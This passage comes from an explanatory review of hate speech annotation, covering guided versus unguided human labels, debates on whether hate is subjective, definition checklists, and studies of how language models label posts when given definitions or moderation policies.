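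*Web(er) of Hate* similarly argues that any definition of hate speech emphasises what its writers consider important and neglects other things, and that guidelines can carry the biases of the people involved. Policies also change. Meta and X have both revised their rules on transphobic hate speech, so labels made under an old version may no longer match the company's current standard. The paper recommends that researchers document the values behind their choices, because no definition can be complete.

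Supporters of prescriptive guidelines can reply that unguided labels can hide minority views too. Suppose one person in five would call a post hateful. If a project asks five people and keeps the majority's answer, the post will be labeled hateful only about 6% of the time. A written rule could protect that minority much better, provided its members have a say in the rule. Publishing the guidelines with the labels also reduces the risk that users will mistake a rule for a fact, though 23 of the 135 datasets in *Web(er) of Hate* report no definition.

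Projects can avoid the problem with majority votes by keeping every answer, as descriptive annotation requires. This preserves how many people would have answered differently, which published guidelines can't convey. But representing a population takes many annotators. Röttger and colleagues estimate dozens or even hundreds per post, and point out that the study with 641 people covered only 15 posts.

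Keeping every answer also preserves mistakes and passing moods. Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to tell a real difference in belief from an error when there is no correct label. If the rough estimate from the repeated German and English labels is close to right, much of the apparent diversity of opinion is inconsistency within individual annotators. Descriptive projects therefore need repeated labels from the same people more than prescriptive ones do, although few datasets of either kind include them.

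### Is hate speech a matter of opinion?

Cercas Curry, Abercrombie and Talat (2024) argue in *Subjective Isms?* that hate speech is not subjective, although both sides of this debate usually accept that it is. They distinguish offence, which is a personal reaction, from hate, which depends on stereotypes and norms that a whole culture shares. On this view, a sexist joke is sexist whether a person finds it funny or hurtful. The paper is partly a criticism of Abercrombie's own approach in the earlier study of repeated labels, which encouraged subjective answers.

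If there is a right answer within a culture about whether a post is hateful, annotators may disagree because some of them failed to recognise hate. The paper cites a finding that white annotators were much worse than Black annotators at identifying anti-Black racism. A minority with relevant experience may then be right when the majority is wrong, so it would be a mistake to give every opinion equal weight. Racist beliefs correlate with lower offensiveness ratings, yet a descriptive dataset records a racist annotator's rating of an anti-Black post as one valid view among others.

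Cercas Curry and colleagues think better guidelines are not enough, because no document can replace a lifetime of experience. They recommend recruiting people who have the relevant background and letting annotators say when they lack it. They also want projects to label hate and offence separately.

The distinction is useful, but it settles fewer cases than it seems to. Cercas Curry and colleagues accept that norms are unclear in borderline cases, and these are the posts annotators disagree about most. They treat the presence of a stereotype as the test of hate speech. Ruth, who sees the refugee sentence as an unfair complaint, could accept that test and still deny that the sentence contains a stereotype. Someone would also have to decide whose norms count when communities in the same country disagree. Cercas Curry and colleagues propose ongoing negotiation with those communities, which might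 produce a better rule, but someone would still have to choose one.

Experience may not produce agreement either. In the data that Dutta and colleagues analysed, LGBTQ and African American annotators agreed among themselves about as poorly as the control pool did. This is a weak test because annotators were asked about toxicity, which is closer to offence than to hate. A stronger test would be to ask members of a targeted group whether posts about that group contain a stereotype, and compare their agreement with that of outsiders.

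### Choosing what to leave open

Röttger and colleagues warn that many datasets fall into an "undesirable middle ground" because their creators neither encourage annotators' own views nor give rules detailed enough to override them. The labels can't be read as a survey of opinion or as the application of a policy. This often happens when dataset creators give annotators a short definition, let them interpret it differently and keep only the majority's answer.

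A mixture of fixed and open questions can still be useful if it is deliberate. Khurana and colleagues (2022), in *Hate Speech Criteria*, divide a definition of hate speech into five choices, drawing on law and social science:

1. Which groups can be targets?
2. Does abuse of a socially dominant group count, and if so, only under stricter conditions?
3. Does it matter who is speaking, for example a politician or a member of the targeted group?
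4. How must the text refer to the group: through a stereotype, a group characteristic or a slur?
5. What could the text lead to? Incitement to violence or hatred usually counts, while discrimination and group insults are optional.

For each choice, a project can set a rule or leave the matter to annotators. Most existing definitions do neither explicitly. Khurana and colleagues reviewed the definitions behind 20 English datasets and found that none took the speaker into account and most did not specify the kind of reference. The definition for Davidson and colleagues' tweet dataset did not state which groups could be targets.

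Khurana and colleagues illustrate their criteria by turning Dutch hate speech law into a series of questions. Annotators first check whether the target belongs to a listed group, defined by race, religion or philosophy of life, gender, sexuality or disability. They then check whether the text refers to the group explicitly. A text that does is hate speech if it incites violence, hatred or discrimination. It is also hate speech if it insults the group, unless the group is defined by gender. Annotators may think the gender exception is wrong, as Khurana and colleagues suggest it might be, but they must apply it because the aim is to follow the law.

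The first question is hard to answer for the refugee sentence because refugees are not on the list. Ruth and Tom would have to decide for themselves whether "refugees" stands for a race or religion here, but with the criteria written down, the project can see exactly which rule is missing.

In a second example, the guidelines leave the choice of target groups open so that researchers can study which groups people see as possible victims of hate speech. The other requirements stay fixed, and annotators answer each question separately. If Ruth says no because she doesn't consider refugees a target group, and Tom says no because he sees no incitement, the researchers can tell the two reasons apart, which they couldn't do with a single yes-or-no label.

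Khurana and colleagues did not test whether the criteria raise agreement. They expect disagreement to persist in borderline cases, since even courts interpret hate speech laws inconsistently. The more certain benefit is that later users of a dataset can see which judgements came from a rule and which from annotators.

### Matching labels to uses

The right kind of label follows from what someone plans to do with it.

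| Use | Suitable labels | Main requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Enforcing a platform's policy or a law | Guided, with detailed guidelines | Published rules, and checks for mistakes and shared bias |
| Studying who finds which posts offensive | Unguided, with every answer kept | Many annotators from a defined population, and information about them |
| Predicting how an audience will react | Unguided, as individual answers or label shares | Annotators who resemble that audience |
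| Measuring prejudice against a group | Guided, with offence labelled separately | Annotators with relevant experience |
| Studying one disputed part of a definition | Guided except on that part | A separate answer to each question |

The same instruction can be right for one use and wrong for another. A note about African American English would help annotators label training data for a moderation system, but it would spoil a study of how people react to the dialect without help. Khurana and colleagues similarly want annotators to be aware of racial bias even when a project collects a range of opinions for training, but they would influence annotators as little as possible when a project studies the bias itself.

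A project with two purposes can ask two questions about each post, such as whether it breaks the policy and whether the annotator finds it offensive. The refugee-tweet experiment showed that people who have just applied a rule may carry it over to the next question, so it is safer to ask different people each question. Using separate annotators costs more, but one set of answers can't reliably serve both purposes.

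## Do language models given guidelines label as guided people do?

Language models given guidelines label only partly as guided people do. Including a definition of hate speech in the prompt can change many of a model's labels, but the changes are about as likely to lower its agreement with the people who originally labelled the posts as to raise it. Some evidence suggests that models do better with fuller guidelines or with past decisions to consult.

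Guided and unguided labels are easier to compare with models than with people. Experiments with people need separate groups, because people can't set aside a definition they have already read. When a model is given separate prompts, one prompt doesn't affect its response to another, so researchers can have it label the same posts with and without a definition. Hou did this on a small scale with GPT-4, which agreed better with people when both had the definition than when neither did.

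However, even a model given no definition has probably been trained on published definitions, platform rules and perhaps the test posts with their labels. Its default labels therefore already reflect a mix of many people's guidelines, so the model is not quite an unguided annotator.

### Adding a definition to the prompt

In *To Jev or Not?*, Paschalides, Pallis and Dikaiakos (2026) tested decision models, which choose from a list of answers instead of writing a reply. The models were Jev (a commercial service), Laya, Decider, Bespoke-Nimble-9B and two small versions of Qwen3.5, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. They also tested CoPE, a model trained to apply written policies.

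Each model labelled 12,975 English texts from four datasets as hate or non-hate. One prompt gave only the task and the two labels. The other added a paraphrase of the dataset's own definition and a description of each label. The additions changed between 2.8% and 27.9% of the decision models' labels, depending on the model and dataset. The table shows the results for Jev. "Corrected" and "spoiled" refer to agreement with the dataset's labels.

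| Dataset | Texts | Changed | Corrected | Spoiled | Accuracy (points) | Macro-F1 (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic (written to fool detectors) | 4,120 | 8.7% | 4.1% | 4.6% | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Measuring Hate Speech (social media comments) | 3,203 | 10.6% | 5.2% | 5.4% | −0.2 | −2.7 |
| HateXplain (social media posts) | 1,924 | 7.9% | 6.1% | 1.8% | +4.3 | +3.9 |
| HateCheck (constructed test cases) | 3,728 | 2.8% | 1.4% | 1.4% | 0.0 | +0.1 |

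With two possible labels, every change either corrects a mismatch with the dataset or creates one, so the change in accuracy is the share of comments corrected minus the share newly mismatched. In the second row, the definition changed Jev's labels for about 340 comments. About 167 of the new labels matched the dataset and 173 did not, so accuracy barely changed.

Macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for hateful and non-hateful texts, fell by 2.7 points in the same row, so the balance between missed hate and false alarms must have shifted.

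Across the 28 combinations of model and dataset, the definition significantly raised macro-F1 in eight, lowered it in eight and had no clear effect in twelve. The larger Qwen model lost 7.2 points on Dynamic and gained 10.3 on HateXplain. CoPE lost about 2 points on every dataset, despite its training.

Having any definition may have mattered more than its details. In early runs, Paschalides and colleagues used a generic definition they had written themselves, which no dataset's annotators had seen. It moved macro-F1 in the same direction as the dataset's own definition in 22 of the 28 combinations.

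Some labels may also have changed only because the prompt was worded differently. Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, controlled for this by rewording definitions without changing their rules. They had Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 label texts under competing definitions of six concepts. For every concept and model, switching definitions changed more labels than rewording them did, so the models responded to the content of the definitions.

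Hate speech was the least sensitive of the six concepts. One likely reason is that the texts were 600 random comments from Jigsaw's Civil Comments, where only about 8% of comments are toxic, so most would be harmless under any definition. If 48 of the 600 were toxic, a definition that changed the labels of 16 of those 48 would affect a third of the toxic comments but less than 3% of the sample.

### Narrow and broad definitions

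Casanova, Kocielnik and Alvarez (2026), in *On the Limits of LLM Adaptability*, studied how much a model's existing concept of toxicity limits the effect of giving it a definition. They tested three Llama models (3.1-8B, 3.1-70B and 3.3-70B), three from Mistral (Mistral-7B, Mistral-Small-24B and Mixtral-8x7B), DeepSeek-V3, GPT-4o-mini and Qwen-2.5-72B. For each model, they sampled 1,000 posts from each of five datasets.

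Giving the models the dataset's own definition raised their average accuracy from 80.3% to 82.0% and changed 11.3% of labels, which implies that it corrected about 6.5% of labels and made about 4.8% wrong. Without the definition, the models had mislabelled 19.7% of posts, so it fixed about a third of their errors. The researchers report a similar figure, 34.8%, across all their prompts, including those with examples. The models corrected only 20.8% of the errors for which they had reported more than 90% confidence.

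Casanova and colleagues also prompted each model to describe the concept in its own words and measured how similar the description was to the dataset's definition. On a given dataset, models with closer descriptions tended to label more accurately (correlation 0.41, 95% CI 0.15 to 0.62). The correlation remained positive when the prompt included the definition, which suggests that the definition did not completely replace the models' own ideas of the concept. But more capable models may simply be better at both describing and labelling.

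The researchers then gave the models definitions from other datasets. The narrow ones required an attack on someone's group identity, while the broad ones also covered general rudeness or veiled insults. In the table, "excess positive labels" is the share of posts the models labelled toxic or hateful minus the share labelled that way in the dataset.

| Borrowed definition | Scope | Labels changed | Excess positive labels (points) | Accuracy |
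|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech (tweets) | Narrow | 23.1% | −12.1 | 78.5% |
| Hate speech (Fox News comments) | Narrow | 17.5% | −7.2 | 82.6% |
| Toxicity in several categories (game chat) | Medium | 15.4% | +0.5 | 79.6% |
| Offensive language (tweets) | Medium | 10.9% | +5.1 | 81.9% |
| Jigsaw's toxicity definition | Broad | 9.2% | +8.8 | 81.1% |
| Toxicity in gaming | Broad | 13.3% | +13.1 | 76.4% |

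Models labelled too few posts positive with narrow definitions and too many with broad ones, as expected if they were applying the criteria. Accuracy was lowest with the gaming definition and the narrow definition from tweets, but this does not mean that models followed those two worst, because the dataset labels came from people who had other definitions. A model that applied the narrow definition perfectly to game chat would label ordinary insults non-hateful, and these labels would count as errors.

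The averages in the table also cover different datasets, because each borrowed definition's average leaves out the dataset it came from. The Fox News definition seems to do slightly better than the datasets' own definitions (82.6% against 82.0%), but its average excludes the Fox News comments, which were among the hardest to label. It is safer to compare definitions on a single dataset. On the Fox News comments, accuracy ranged from 61.6% with the gaming definition to 78.4% with the narrow definition from tweets. The models' reported confidence hardly varied with the definition, so it did not help identify a mismatch.

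All nine models date from 2025 or earlier. Paschalides and colleagues tested two newer models, GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-6 Sol, but always gave them a definition, so the results can't show how much the definition changed the models' labels. OpenAI has since released GPT-6.2 Sol.

### Testing whether a model follows the rule

*Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?* (2026) points out that agreement with human labels doesn't show whether a model follows the coding rules in its prompt. A model can match people's labels by using its own concept of hate speech, or follow the rules exactly and disagree with people who didn't.

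Researchers can separate these possibilities by making the definition conflict with the label's name, for example by attaching the definition of hate speech to the label "neutral". Mamaev and colleagues describe an experiment in which He and colleagues shuffled names and definitions this way. Every method scored below 0.20 on a version of F1, which suggests that the models relied heavily on the familiar names.

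Researchers can also give a model two policies that require different answers. *Alignment Inertia* (2026) includes a permissive policy, which removes only explicit dehumanisation, and a restrictive one, which removes anything that could be considered disrespectful to a group and adds "When in doubt, remove." The sentence "the refugees will live off our money" would probably stay up under the first and come down under the second. If a model gave the same answer under both, researchers could tell without human labels that it was failing to apply at least one of them.

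### Detectors trained on guided labels

Before it became common to put definitions in prompts, a detector usually learned a definition only through the labels in its training data. In *DEFVERIFY*, Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens (2024) tested how well models trained this way reflected the definitions behind their datasets. They used the earlier *Hate Speech Criteria* to record which target groups and kinds of abuse six datasets' definitions included, excluded or didn't mention. They then trained two small language models, fBERT and RoBERTa, on each dataset and tested them on an expanded version of HateCheck. Because HateCheck's examples are simple, the researchers expected at least 80% accuracy on anything a definition covered.

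Most of the detectors performed poorly. Those trained on HateXplain missed most of the hate speech. Those trained on the Dynamic dataset did best, but they flagged attacks on white people, even though that dataset's definition of hate speech excludes such attacks.

The training data suggests some reasons for the detectors' failures. In Talat and Hovy's dataset on racism and sexism, only 64 training tweets contained the word "black", and annotators had marked only 11 of those as racist. In Measuring Hate Speech, one comment calling men trash was labelled "hate" and two similar comments were not. The first dataset lacks relevant examples and the second has inconsistent labels, so a detector's failure does not by itself show that annotators ignored their guidelines.

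Khurana and colleagues left out prompted language models, partly because those models might have seen the test data during training. fBERT and RoBERTa are much older and smaller than current models, but a newer detector would still have to learn the definition from the same labels.

### Judging through a checklist

A model can also answer several narrow questions, as the annotators in the Maltese pilot did. *xList-Hate* (Girón, Miralles and colleagues, 2026) uses ten yes-or-no questions, such as whether a text targets a protected group, blames a group for social problems or quotes hateful language without endorsing it. A model answered each question in a separate prompt. A decision tree, a short series of if-then rules learned from labelled posts, then combined the answers.

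The researchers tested eight models: Llama 3 with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters, Gemma 3 with 4, 12 and 27 billion, and Mistral with 7 and 24 billion. Gemma 3 is older than the Gemma 4 model that Mamaev and colleagues tested. The researchers measured AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen hateful post scores higher than a randomly chosen non-hateful one. The checklist produced a higher AUC than a direct question about hate speech in 37 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. For the largest Gemma model on HateXplain, it raised AUC from 0.605 to 0.802.

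Paschalides and colleagues also split definitions into questions but combined the answers with fixed rules. On the three datasets other than HateCheck, this significantly raised macro-F1 in six of 30 comparisons and lowered it in eleven. Neither GPT model showed a clear gain. On HateCheck, splitting cut the share of hateful texts that Decider detected from 76% to 17%, because one "no" was enough to label a text as not hateful.

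The difference may be mainly because the decision tree learned from labelled posts how much each checklist answer should count, while the direct prompt used no labelled data. The checklist prompts also included explanations and examples, which the direct prompt lacked. Girón and colleagues tested the trees on datasets they had not been trained on, so the trees were not just reproducing one dataset's labels. Still, a fair test of splitting the judgement into separate questions would give the direct prompt the same examples and labelled data.

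### Models that apply a written policy

Some recent systems take a platform's policy as input, so changing the policy requires a new prompt rather than new training labels. *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Content Moderation with Large Language Models* (2025) describes the task as estimating the probability that a post violates a policy, given the text of both. *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) presents a compact model that accepts a custom policy written in ordinary language. The system in *Classification is a RAG problem* (2025) retrieves passages from a detailed hate speech policy that includes explanations and borderline examples, much like the guidelines people receive.

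Long policies can cause practical problems for models as well as people. In one setting of *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), posts with several images took up so much of the prompt that the researchers kept only the policy's labels.

Past decisions can help a model interpret a policy. In *Benchmarking System One Models in Online Moderation*, Mazzoni and Failla (2026) gave the models Jev and Laya written rules, including Facebook's hate speech policy divided into 41 categories. In some conditions, they added the five past cases most similar to the post, along with the decisions on them. These cases generally made Jev better at identifying which rule a post had broken. Laya often flagged more or fewer posts without getting better at telling violations from acceptable posts.

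### How models compare with people

Language models given short definitions produce results similar to people's. When Korre and colleagues gave new annotators a dataset's original definition of hate speech, at least 18% of the labels probably changed. A model that fails to reproduce a dataset's labels from its definition may therefore be doing no worse than new annotators would.

There is less evidence on how detailed guidelines affect models than on how they affect people. Mamaev and colleagues report that in experiments by He and colleagues, macro-F1 rose from 0.457 with label names only to 0.633 with fuller instructions. Similarly, Röttger and colleagues found a large gain in agreement among people with detailed guidelines, but they compared annotators with each other, whereas F1 measures how well labels match existing ones.

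That kind of agreement is hard to measure with models. A model set to pick its most probable answer will usually give the same labels every time, whereas the annotators studied by Abercrombie and colleagues changed 25.5% of their labels when they repeated the task. Adding a definition changed fewer than 25.5% of labels in 27 of the 28 combinations that Paschalides and colleagues tested. Running one model a thousand times is more like asking one annotator a thousand times than asking a thousand independent annotators, because the runs can all repeat the same mistake.

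Comparing different models is better, although they may share mistakes because they learned from similar text. The closest equivalent of the human experiments would be to measure kappa between several models, first without giving them a definition and then with one. Paschalides and colleagues collected labels that would allow this, but they compared each model's labels only with the datasets' labels.

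Whether a model's labels match human labels also depends on which guidelines the people had. The Dynamic dataset's definition excludes attacks on people for being white, while HateXplain counts white people as possible targets. A model that labels such an attack hateful is therefore wrong by the Dynamic dataset's standard but right by HateXplain's.
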